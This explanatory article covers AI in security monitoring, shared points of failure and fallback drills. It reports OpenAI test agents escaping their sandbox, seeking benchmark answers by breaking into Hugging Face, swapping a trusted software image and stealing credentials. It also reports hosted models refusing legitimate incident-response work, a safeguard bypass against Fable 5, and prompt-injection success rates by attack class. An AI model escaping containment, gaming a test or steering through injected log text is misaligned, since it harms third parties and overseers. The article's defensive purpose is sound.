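# Relying on AI for security monitoring and attack attribution: shared points of failure and independent checks

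## How AI came to watch networks and investigate attacks

Organisations that run computer networks have to assume that someone will break in, so they watch for signs of it. The team that does this, together with its tools, is called the security operations centre (SOC). It collects records of activity on the organisation's machines, looks for possible attacks, works out what the attacker did and tries to stop the attacker. Sometimes it also tries to identify who the attacker was.

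Software has done part of this work since the 1980s, when researchers began comparing each user's behaviour with a statistical profile of that user's past. Hand-written rules came to do much of the detection, and developers later added classifiers trained on examples of harmless and malicious activity. These rules and classifiers take a fixed set of fields and return a match or a score. In about 2023, security suppliers began building language models into their products. These models can process raw log lines, commands, scripts and emails and produce prose, so they can take on work that people used to do, such as deciding whether a warning matters and writing up what happened. Much of their appeal comes from the volume of warnings, since a large security operations centre (SOC) may receive tens of thousands a day, most of them false or trivial. Surveys of this research include *Large Language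 Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026).

In July 2026, AI agents (language models that run tools and commands on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The agents used models that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing at the time. Hugging Face also relied largely on AI to detect and reconstruct the attack, and the published accounts show several steps of a security operations center's (SOC's) work under strain.

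### From a login to a name

In a hypothetical case, a clerk in the accounts department of a Paris firm signs in from home at 02:40, and the same account signs in from Singapore at 03:12.

The sign-in service records each event, including the time, the account, the network address, the type of device and whether the second factor (a code or a prompt on the clerk's phone) succeeded. Records that computers, networks and applications produce about their own activity are called *telemetry*. At this stage, AI does little beyond helping engineers convert records from different products into a common format. The records go into storage unread, along with millions of others. No model can later recover a detail that the sign-in service didn't record.

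The next step is detection, and a common rule looks for impossible travel. Paris and Singapore are some 10,700 kilometres apart, so covering that distance in 32 minutes would take a speed of about 20,000 kilometres an hour. A classifier would compute a score from the hour, the device, the address and the clerk's habits. Both methods need little enough computing power to run on every record. Language models usually need too much for that, so they more often help write the rules or read only the records the rules have flagged. The rule can easily be wrong, because the clerk may have switched on a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country. In a firm with 200,000 harmless logins a day, a single rule that wrongly flags one in a thousand of them produces 200 false alarms a day.

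When the rule fires, the detection tool issues an *alert*, a notice that some activity may be an attack, and assigns it a severity. Traditionally, whoever writes the rule sets the severity in advance. A language model can now restate the alert in plain words, group it with related alerts and propose a different severity. This matters because severity determines who sees the alert and when. Whoever is on call gets a phone call about a high-severity alert, while a low-severity one waits in a queue for a junior analyst.

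Alerting went wrong during an intrusion at Hugging Face in July. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted its telemetry, and the correlation of several signals flagged the compromise. But two later accounts, one from the security training site TryHackMe and the other Tech Trenches' blog post *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, say the system connected the signals but did not alert the on-call team. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, from the IT company noze, places the fault one step earlier, in the correlation. Both noze and TryHackMe say the severity stayed too low. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that Hugging Face's defences had blocked many of the attacker's requests over several days without anyone reacting, and that log platforms often classify blocked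 attempts as informational. The intrusion ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

*Triage* means sorting alerts into those to investigate and those to close. For the Paris login, an analyst would look up the clerk's travel plans, check whether the Singapore address belongs to a VPN and decide within a few minutes. Older automation suppresses known nuisances and ranks the remaining alerts. A language model can read the alert and the same background records, then return a *verdict*, such as "harmless" or "intrusion", with a paragraph of reasons. Some organisations have an analyst confirm the verdict, while others let the system close the alert itself. When the system closes alerts itself, no one sees a *miss* (a real attack that the system judged harmless or never flagged)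 unless someone later samples the closed alerts.

Having a person read the alerts does not guarantee a timely response either. On 27 June, about two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected a scan for open ports across the company's research network. Responders traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test, which were using a package server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In its August technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

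Suppose the Paris analyst passes the login on to an investigator, who wants to know whether the account then opened the mailbox after 03:12, or did something else, such as creating a rule that forwards invoices to an outside address. With older tools, the investigator writes such questions in a query language and sees the results as a graph. A language model can translate a question from everyday language into a query, and an agent can choose the queries itself, read the results and write a *reconstruction*, a description of what the attacker did and in what order. Senior analysts read the reconstruction first. Managers usually receive the summary and seldom look at the records behind it.

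In its investigation, Hugging Face ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to build a timeline, list the stolen credentials and extract *indicators of compromise*, traces such as addresses or file fingerprints that others can search for in their own systems. The company estimates that the work took hours instead of the usual days. The work was difficult partly because the attacker had split, scrambled and compressed its data. According to noze, a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets in them, and investigators found the rest after reproducing the attacker's key.

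Responding to the Paris login would mean locking the account, ending its open sessions and deleting the forwarding rule. SOCs have long kept scripts that carry out such steps in a fixed order. A language model can propose the steps for a particular case, or carry them out if the organisation has granted it the necessary rights. A false alarm (harmless activity that the system judged to be an attack) does more harm here than in the queue, because it locks the clerk out of the account, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the clerk tries to sign in the next morning. The response at Hugging Face was much larger. The company closed the vulnerable code paths, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials.

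*Attribution* is a judgement about which machine, person, group, state or AI system carried out an attack. The Singapore address identifies a machine, probably a rented one. It is harder to establish who rented it, and harder still to establish whom that person was working for. Analysts have traditionally compared addresses, malicious code and working hours with those of earlier attacks. A language model can make the comparison against a large body of published reports and will readily supply a name. That name is then passed outside the SOC to directors, insurers, the police and perhaps the press, who may no longer know whose judgement it was. TryHackMe uses the Hugging Face case to advise trainees to keep separate public statements about the attacker apart, because merging them is a quick way to write a wrong incident report.

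### The products that do the work

Four types of product divide these steps among them, though suppliers increasingly sell them in one package.

An *endpoint agent* is a program on each laptop or server that monitors the programs, files and connections there. It can stop a program or cut the machine off from the network, which requires deep access to the operating system. This use of "agent" predates language models, and rules and small classifiers do most of the detecting. A *central log platform*, or SIEM (security information and event management system), collects and stores telemetry and alerts from the whole organisation and applies rules across them. An *AI assistant*, usually a chat window used alongside these tools, explains a script or summarises an alert when an analyst asks. An *autonomous triage agent*, the subject of *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026),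 takes alerts from the queue without being asked, runs its own queries and returns a verdict.

These products are not interchangeable. In the Paris case, the endpoint agent on the clerk's laptop may record nothing unusual because the thief signed in from another computer. The log platform holds the decisive record if the sign-in service sends its records there. The four products also don't provide four independent checks. An assistant and a triage agent commonly read from the same log platform and may call the same language model, so their agreement is weak evidence if the platform never received the record or the model misreads it.

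### The intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an AI agent to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, the company had reduced their refusals and switched off the classifiers that block dangerous requests from customers. The test environment was supposed to have no direct access to the internet. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the package server, inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test, and tried to get them.

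The dates come from the two companies: the 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) and its replay page, OpenAI's statement acknowledging its part (2026), and OpenAI's later technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents under test at OpenAI reach the public internet | OpenAI |
| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | First action that Hugging Face later recovered | Hugging Face |
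| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset | OpenAI |
| 11 July | A malicious dataset makes a Hugging Face production server return its own secrets; the agents later run commands on such servers | OpenAI |
| 12 July | The agents extend their control to further groups of machines | OpenAI |
| 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Last recovered action | Schneier |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion; it does not know which model drove the attack | Hugging Face |
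| 21 July | OpenAI states that its own models, under test, were responsible | OpenAI |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes its detailed timeline | Hugging Face |

Press reports give the length of the attack as either four and a half days or two and a half, and both are right. The longer period runs from the first recovered action to the last, and includes the time the agents spent building a base on other companies' systems. The shorter period is the time they spent inside Hugging Face, which the company described as "roughly two and a half days" in text that skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That fits OpenAI's dates for the compromise, 11 to 13 July.

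The usual figure of about 17,600 actions also covers the longer period. Hugging Face's replay page gives the exact total as 17,613, and noze lists the daily counts: 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. The last three days account for 12,699 actions, or 72 per cent. Most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reported, so the total is a better measure of the attacker's persistence than of the damage. The total is also a minimum, because it includes only the actions that investigators "were able to recover". *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the company's summary, which contains this qualification. The investigators recovered the actions from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine and matched them with Hugging Face's own records.

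On 16 July Hugging Face could describe the attacker's method in some detail, and suspected that the agents ran on a framework made for security research. It could not tell whether the model behind them was *hosted*, which means it runs on its provider's computers, or *open-weight*, which means its parameters are published and anyone can run it. Five days later, after the two companies had compared evidence, OpenAI identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to the unreleased model. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour separately.

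### Five ways in which reliance can fail

In the Paris login example, the AI might judge the login harmless while the thief is reading invoices. This error can have several different causes, and a check that exposes one may miss the others.

Attackers can write part of what the AI reads, because almost every log contains text they chose, such as file names, commands and even the user name typed into a sign-in form. When a language model treats such text as an instruction, this is called *prompt injection*. Misleading data can also do harm without containing any instruction. SANS, a security training institute, describes the Hugging Face events as polluted with the agents' monologues and with benchmark code that resembled malicious software. The appropriate check is to plant hostile text in test telemetry and see whether the AI's verdict changes.

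Or someone may have altered the tool. During the July tests, an OpenAI agent made the company's package server store a software image the agent had chosen under the name of a trusted one. Any system that later asked for the trusted image could have received the substitute, although OpenAI found no evidence that one did. An attacker can replace a security product the same way. Comparing the fingerprints of programs, model files and configuration with those of known good copies will expose such a substitution. This check is less useful for a hosted model, because the customer has no model file to compare and can only rerun a fixed set of test alerts to see whether the answers have changed.

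An AI model sometimes fails to return a verdict on an alert. A hosted model depends on a network connection, an account and the provider's willingness to answer, and the hosted models that Hugging Face first tried refused to analyse the attack. If the security operations centre (SOC) has designed its queue carelessly, an alert might expire unread while it waits for a verdict. To prepare for this, the SOC needs to list the defences that rely on the same product, model or provider, and to practise switching that provider off and working with the replacement.

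A more troubling possibility is that the model misleads its user or favours the party it is examining. It might endorse an analyst's first guess because training has rewarded agreement, or treat a copy of itself, or its own developer, too gently. In the Hugging Face case, until OpenAI came forward, an investigator could have unknowingly asked an OpenAI model to analyse an attack by OpenAI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the developer Z.ai, but it did so because of the refusals. It had not identified the suspect, so it could not have been trying to avoid this conflict. The remedy is a second opinion from people and from other developers' models, based on the same records. Where a single company holds the evidence about its own systems, outsiders need access to that evidence too.

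Finally, the AI may be wrong even when no attacker has tampered with its data and its software has no fault. A thief and a clerk who both use a VPN can leave much the same record. A SOC can estimate how often this happens by staging attacks and counting the AI's misses. Testing a reconstruction means tracing each claim back to a protected copy of the original record. To test an attribution, the investigator can remove the clues that an attacker could have planted as a *false flag*, to make the attack look like someone else's work, and see whether the AI still arrives at the same name.

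## Finding defences that would fail together, and preparing to work without them

A firm can buy its security products from several competing suppliers and still lose them all at once, because the suppliers may rent the same cloud or call the same language model. A security team can look for such overlaps by drawing up a *dependency register*, a table with a row for each defence and a column for each thing the defence needs to work. Here is one for the Paris firm, with invented suppliers.

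| Defence | Vendor | Underlying model | Cloud | Update channel | Credentials | Log source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint agent | A | A's own classifiers, on each machine | Cloud 1 | A's automatic feed | Company sign-in | Each machine |
| Log platform | B | None (rules only) | Cloud 1 | B's monthly release | Company sign-in | All sources |
| AI assistant | B | M, hosted | Cloud 1 | Model provider, at any time | Company sign-in | Log platform |
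| Triage agent | C | M, hosted | Cloud 2 | Model provider, at any time | Key stored in cloud 2 | Log platform |
| Email filter | D | M, hosted | Cloud 2 | D's automatic feed | Company sign-in | Mail server |

The team looks down each column for repeated entries. Four vendors supply the five defences, but three of the defences use the same hosted model, M, to make their judgements. Four of the defences need the company's own sign-in service. If that service goes down, analysts can't open the consoles they would use to find out why. If the log platform stops receiving records, the assistant and the triage agent will both keep answering from old ones.

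The model column is the hardest to fill in, because customers often can't see which model a product uses. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists a SOC analyst agent from Proofpoint, an expert service from SentinelOne and an exposure analysis from Palo Alto Networks, all of which use OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counts more than 35 such products and services. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company's partners already sell products that triage alerts with its Claude Opus models and are now adding the stronger Mythos 5. Customers of these products work in the partner's interface and receive a finished alert or patch. A firm could therefore buy from three competitors and depend on one model provider without knowing it.

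A security team has to ask each vendor which model the product calls, whether a second provider takes over if the first fails, and what happens to an alert if the model doesn't respond. It should record the date of each answer, since a vendor can change models during a contract.

### What a shared provider does to the odds

Suppose three tools each fail on 1 per cent of days, or three to four days a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on a given day is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. That would happen about once every 2,700 years.

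Now suppose that all three tools call the same hosted model, and that the model's provider causes half of each tool's failures. The provider is then down on 0.5 per cent of days, so all three tools fail together about 1.8 days a year, 5,000 times as often as if their failures were independent. The tools' separate faults would all coincide on only about one day in eight million.

Adding a fourth tool that calls the same model does not reduce the 0.5 per cent of days on which all the tools fail together. Replacing one of the three with a tool that shares nothing with the other two cuts this to about one day in 54 years. The remaining pair still fail together on about 0.5 per cent of days, but the replacement is down on only 1 per cent of those days.

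Even a small shared cause can account for most joint failures. If the provider causes only one failure in twenty, all three tools still fail together on one day in 2,000, which is 500 times as often as independence would predict. If joint failures occur on 0.5 per cent of days, about one firm in six would go a whole year without seeing one, so the register is better evidence than a short outage log. The 1 per cent failure rate and the half share attributed to the provider are assumptions, and a team should use its own figures. The calculation covers only outages, but several models can also make the same mistake while all of them are running.

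### Two outages that began with a data file

The security company CrowdStrike released an update to Falcon, its endpoint agent, at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update crashed more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Part of Falcon runs in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, and starts early in the boot process so that it can monitor other programs as they load. A serious error in the kernel stops the whole computer.

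CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the error. The company sends out files of matching rules between full releases of Falcon, so that the agent can recognise new attack techniques without new code. In February 2024 it introduced a type of rule for attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the code that fed the rules supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for months because every rule accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never had to look it up. The 12 automated test cases also accepted any value there, so they couldn't expose the fault. One of two rules released on 19 July required a particular value in that field. Falcon tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, which meant reading memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows. A checking program had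 passed the file beforehand because it was also written for 21 fields. Microsoft's certification programme had tested Falcon only with the rule files that existed at the time of certification.

AI played no part in the outage. Falcon contains trained models, but CrowdStrike describes the rule files as separate from them. The outage illustrates the danger of a single security product that has deep access to millions of machines and updates them through one channel. Because crashed computers send no telemetry, the outage also weakened customers' defences.

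CrowdStrike then added a check on the length of the list, tests that use a specific value in every field, and a trial of each new rule in the software that will read it. More importantly, a new rule now goes to a small group of machines first and reaches larger groups only after a waiting period, and customers can choose where and when they receive it. If the faulty rule had gone first to 1 per cent of the machines that crashed, it would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

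The Cloudflare outage on 18 November 2025 is more closely related to AI. Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. One of its filters is a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot, an automated program. The model needs a file that lists its *features*, the traits of a request it uses for scoring. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes and sends it across its entire network.

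According to Cloudflare's (2025) post-mortem, engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the feature file didn't specify which part of the database to read, so after the change it returned duplicates. The file usually held about 60 features, and the traffic software had room for 200. When a file over that limit arrived, the software stopped with an error, and from 11:28 visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. ThousandEyes (2025), an internet monitoring service, observed from outside Cloudflare that requests failed when the bot filter tried to evaluate them.

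For customers still on an older version of the traffic software, requests went through, but every one received a bot score of zero. Any customer with a rule to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors. This version of the fault is more worrying for a SOC because the product kept running and returning scores.

Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. The network was recovering and failing again every few minutes, because they were updating the database machine by machine and good and bad files alternated. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on someone else's infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. The engineers were confident of the real trigger at 13:37, 129 minutes after the first errors, and had a good copy of the file in place 53 minutes later. Meanwhile, most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel, because the login page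 depended on another Cloudflare product that had failed. Customers may therefore have needed Cloudflare to be working before they could route traffic around it. The credentials column of the register is meant to catch this kind of circular dependency.

A careless database query and software that couldn't handle a long file caused the outage, not the bot model itself. But the fault spread through a channel that existed because the model had to be updated with fresh data. Cloudflare promised to check its own files as strictly as customers' input and to add more switches for turning a feature off everywhere at once. ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

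Both companies sent their files out fast because attackers change their methods, and a customer without the latest rule is exposed to the new ones. But when a file can stop every machine at once, delaying it by an hour or two on most of them still seems worthwhile, unless an attack that uses the new technique is already spreading. Releasing updates in stages also limits the damage from one that someone has tampered with.

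### When the model refuses, or its provider withdraws it

In July, Hugging Face's investigators couldn't use the hosted models they wanted for their work, even though the models were running normally.

The team began its log analysis with leading models from commercial providers. To reconstruct the attack, it had to submit large quantities of real attack commands, the code that had exploited the servers, and traces of the channel the attacker used to control its tools. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

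The team then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and was able to process the whole log. This also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log inside the company, a benefit the team hadn't planned for. The model was only about a month old at the time. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it.

Hugging Face did not name the providers or give their nationality, but Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, and The Stack describe the models as American. Forlini also credits GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack, although Hugging Face credits it only with the analysis afterwards. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, told Forlini that responders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an incident. Delangue has a stake in this, because his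 business is built on open models and he has opposed restrictions on them. The company was milder in its disclosure, writing that the episode was no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Safeguards of this kind block some honest work by design. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how its classifiers, small AI systems that inspect each request, block a range of requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this range much wider than before for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute told CSO that the system had rerouted his routine incident-response and forensic tasks. It is unknown whether Hugging Face ran into these particular classifiers.

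Rerouting deserves its own entry in the register. A SOC may have tested its triage with one model and then receive answers from another, and this switch is most likely on the alerts that look most like an attack. If notice of the switch reaches only the software that sent the request, no analyst will see it.

A government can also cause every customer to lose access to a model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model: Fable 5, which went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for organisations that defend important software. On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and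 its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that both models would be shut off for every customer. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting the order lifted, said its own assessment was that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government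 restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it had become unavailable.

The known effects on defenders were modest. Glasswing partners had had Mythos 5 for only three days, too little time to build much around it. Some of them, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept an earlier version, Mythos Preview (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was invited to join the programme and then learned that it could not have access (Techzine, *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*). It started testing Mythos 5 about three months late, without the newer version 5.1 (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*). Anthropic's other models ran throughout,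 so customers lost only the two most capable ones, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out. None of these accounts describes an attack that went unnoticed because of the suspension. But a SOC that had moved its triage to Fable 5 in the week of its release would have lost the model without warning on a Friday evening.

### What providers now offer to verified defenders

Both OpenAI and Anthropic now relax their safeguards for security teams that prove who they are. OpenAI says its programme, Daybreak, includes 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. According to CyberScoop, the programme has two levels. Daybreak Blue offers GPT-5.6 Sol with lower safeguards for work such as incident response and malware analysis, and Daybreak Red offers a model trained to find and test vulnerabilities.

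Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and the lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response, malware analysis and writing detection rules. Applicants go through an identity check, describe their work, and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. On most products, approval takes effect only after an administrator assigns the access to the right people. A firm that investigates incidents for clients needs a further approval, which Anthropic aims to decide on in about a week.

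The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, so if a team had applied for access only when it discovered them, a two-day wait could have lasted for most of the attack. A team should apply in advance, then send the model real attack material from an old case to confirm that the access works.

Approval also has limits that preparation can't remove. Anthropic warns members that they may still get refusals on permitted work. It generally requires them to let it retain their data, which may rule out sending the contents of a client's mailbox. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its rules. Membership would not have helped on 12 June, because the organisations that lost access to Mythos 5 were already trusted partners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a broader shift in which AI developers help to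 decide which defenders get the best tools. A verified account is a good first choice for an investigation, but the fallback has to be something the provider can't switch off.

### One supplier or several

Many security teams are moving to fewer suppliers, even though using more could reduce their dependence on shared components. One reason is that a single platform can connect related events. In the Paris case, the Singapore login and the forwarding rule could each have an innocent explanation. A platform that holds both records can connect them and raise one serious alert, while two separate products may raise two minor ones that nobody reads together. Hugging Face's own detection depended on such a correlation. A single platform also has fewer connections between products where records can go missing, fewer consoles for analysts to learn, and fewer programs with deep access to every machine.

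The best-known argument on the other side is *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (2003), by Dan Geer and six co-authors. It compares the dominance of Microsoft Windows, which then ran on nearly all personal computers, to a *monoculture*, a field planted with one variety of crop. Identical computers have identical flaws, so an attacker who finds one flaw can use it almost everywhere, and a worm can spread from machine to machine with little resistance. The paper argues that governments and critical industries should run a mixture of systems. The CrowdStrike outage followed the same pattern, though no attacker was involved.

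Part of their case is that no single buyer bears all the harm from a shared failure. The most popular endpoint agent may be a sensible choice for one hospital, but if every hospital in the region uses it, a bad update stops them all at once, and none can take the others' patients. An individual hospital has little reason to pay for a less popular product to prevent that.

However, using several security products can make a firm easier to break into. If three products each have a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker into the network, and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one product has such a flaw is about 3 per cent. More products do improve detection, since an alert from any one of them may be enough to expose the attacker, and the firm misses the attack only when all three fail. A second product is therefore more useful if it only monitors the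 network than if it can also make changes. A detector that reads copies of network traffic and cannot change anything adds little for an attacker to exploit.

The Paris firm could therefore compromise by keeping one main platform to collect and correlate records, and adding one detector with a different vendor, a different model or none, a separate login and its own source of records. By the earlier arithmetic, that one independent tool is worth more than several that share a provider. The firm shouldn't run two endpoint agents on every laptop just for variety, because each would need deep access to the operating system.

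### What financial regulators require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) puts some of this reasoning into law. It has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies since 17 January 2025, and it requires each company to keep a register of its contracts for IT services. Before a company signs a contract that supports a critical or important function, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already relies on that supplier, or on closely connected ones, for other such services. It must weigh the alternatives, plan how to leave the supplier and test that plan. It must also test its continuity plans at least once a year. European supervisors can designate a technology supplier as critical to the financial sector and then oversee it directly.

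DORA lets a bank put everything with one supplier if it has assessed the risk and can show a workable exit plan. A hosted model that triages a bank's alerts would normally fall under the law's broad definition of a technology service. If the bank reaches the model through a security vendor, though, its contract is with the vendor, and its register of contracts lists the model provider only as a subcontractor, if at all. The register also has no obvious place for update channels, shared logins or log sources, so the bank's SOC still needs its own table of dependencies.

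British law similarly lets the Treasury designate suppliers as critical third parties, which then have to meet the financial regulators' resilience rules. In the United States, three federal banking agencies issued joint guidance in 2023 on managing suppliers from selection to termination, but the guidance does not bind banks as DORA does.

### Working without the AI

A fallback plan starts with controlling how updates are installed. Wherever a vendor allows it, the team should send new software and rule files to a small group of machines first, then wait before updating the rest. The first group needs one machine of every important type, including a server and a laptop in daily use, because a fault may appear on only one type. The team should keep the previous version and know how to restore it without the vendor's console. Staged updates may be impossible for a hosted model, because its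 provider may change it at any time. The team can then ask for a fixed version where the provider offers one, and keep a less capable tool ready for when the provider retires that version.

The next task is to limit what the AI can do unsupervised. In the Cloudflare fault, every request received the same score. If a similar fault made a triage agent label all of the Paris firm's 200,000 daily logins as intrusions, an unlimited automatic response would lock out every employee, including the analysts. A cap of, say, 20 automatic account locks an hour would contain the damage. After that, the agent could still raise alerts, but a person would have to approve each lock. An attacker could exploit the cap by triggering 20 false alarms and then using a twenty-first account, so reaching the cap should set off a phone call to whoever is on duty.

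The automatic actions should also be easy to undo. The agent can lock an account, end its sessions, cut a laptop off from the network or quarantine a suspicious file, and an analyst can reverse each of these in minutes. A person should approve deleting a file, wiping a machine or revoking a key that many services use. It helps if each automatic action expires after a few hours unless someone confirms it, so that a forgotten mistake gets undone. On a night when nobody is on duty, the expiry would also let a real attacker back in, so locks on accounts with wide powers should stay until an analyst removes them. The team also needs at least one emergency account that the AI can't lock and that works without the company's sign-in service. Such an account is valuable to a thief, so its credentials belong in a safe, and any use of it should raise an alert.

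A second model is useful only if the team has tested it on the work. The test set should come from old incidents and include genuine attack commands and malicious code, since a model that handles clean examples may refuse real ones. The team runs the set through both models and records refusals, errors and the time taken. An open-weight model on the firm's own machines covers cases that a second hosted model might not, such as a government order or an internet outage. The team must download it beforehand, because the download site may itself be under attack, as one of the main ones was in July. The hardware also has to be free when the incident begins, and a smaller firm that rents it from cloud 1 has another dependency to list in the cloud column.

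Some days the team will have no model. The impossible-travel rule in the Paris firm produces 200 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly 17 hours, a little more than two analysts' full shifts, which is tiring but possible. At that rate, a SOC with 20,000 alerts a day would need more than 200 analysts, so it has to decide in advance which alerts people will read. It might start with those on administrators' accounts, the sign-in service and backups. It should store the rest for later review and not let them expire. If the AI hasn't given a verdict on an alert within a set time, perhaps ten minutes, the alert should go to a person at its original severity.

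Only a timed drill will show whether these preparations work. The drill leader switches the provider off on a Saturday night, without telling the analysts on duty, and starts a harmless staged attack half an hour later. The team records when someone noticed that verdicts had stopped, when the first alert reached a person, when the second model gave its first answer and whether anyone caught the attack. As a rough comparison, an automated test at Cloudflare picked up the fault 3 minutes after the first customer errors. Engineers opened an incident call after 7 minutes, but did not have the first partial bypass in place until 97 minutes after those errors.

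Blocking the provider's address at the firm's own firewall won't always simulate an outage, because many security products call the model from the vendor's cloud. In that case, the team has to ask the vendor to cut the connection or switch off the whole product. It should run a second drill with the company's sign-in service unavailable, since that service appears in four of the five rows. If a console needs a login that nobody had listed, the team adds it to the register and repeats the drill.

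## Testing whether attackers can steer the AI through the data it reads

Attackers can try prompt injection on a SOC's AI without breaking into anything. A web server's log stores the address each visitor requested and the description their browser gave of itself, and the sender can write almost anything in either. The same is true of many email headers. In the Paris case, the thief chooses the device description that comes with the login and the name of the mailbox rule that forwards the invoices, but not the time that the sign-in service stamps on the login or its record of whether the second factor succeeded.

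A rule that compares times and places does not use the device description, so text planted there cannot affect it. A language model receives the SOC's instructions and the log entries as one run of text, and nothing in that text reliably stops it from treating a sentence in a log as an instruction. Prompt injection through a web page works only if the AI opens the page, but in a SOC the logging system delivers the attacker's text to the AI. A single request can contain both the attack and a message meant to excuse it.

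### One experiment, task by task

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often such messages work. They gave a language model three tasks: classifying a log entry, summarising it and recommending a response (remediation). For each task they generated 200 entries, 120 of them malicious, and added text to one attacker-controlled field in every malicious entry. The text belonged to one of four classes. A *direct override* tells the model to ignore its instructions. A *persona hijack* claims to come from someone in authority, such as the SOC's administrator. *Context manipulation* imitates the formatting around the log, so that the entry seems to have ended and an official conclusion seems to follow. An *obfuscated payload* is made to look like encoded data.

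They tested each class under four defence settings. The naive setting has no defence. The structured setting puts each field between labelled tags and tells the model that the contents are untrusted. The sanitised setting also replaces suspicious phrases. The constrained setting keeps the tags, doesn't replace phrases, and limits the model's answer to a few fixed forms. An injection counted as successful if the model labelled an attack harmless, left it out of a summary or played it down, or recommended doing nothing about it.

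| Task and class of text | Naive | Structured | Sanitised | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: persona hijack | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification: context manipulation | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Classification: average of all four classes | 21% | 8% | 11% | 12% |
| Summary: persona hijack | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary: context manipulation | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
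| Summary: average of all four classes | 38% | 31% | 19% | 16% |
| Remediation: persona hijack | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Remediation: context manipulation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Remediation: average of all four classes | 21% | 13% | 9% | 8% |

The averages understate the risk because they include two classes that an attacker would soon abandon. Obfuscated payloads never succeeded. Direct overrides never got the AI to label an attack harmless, though they spoiled up to 15 per cent of summaries.

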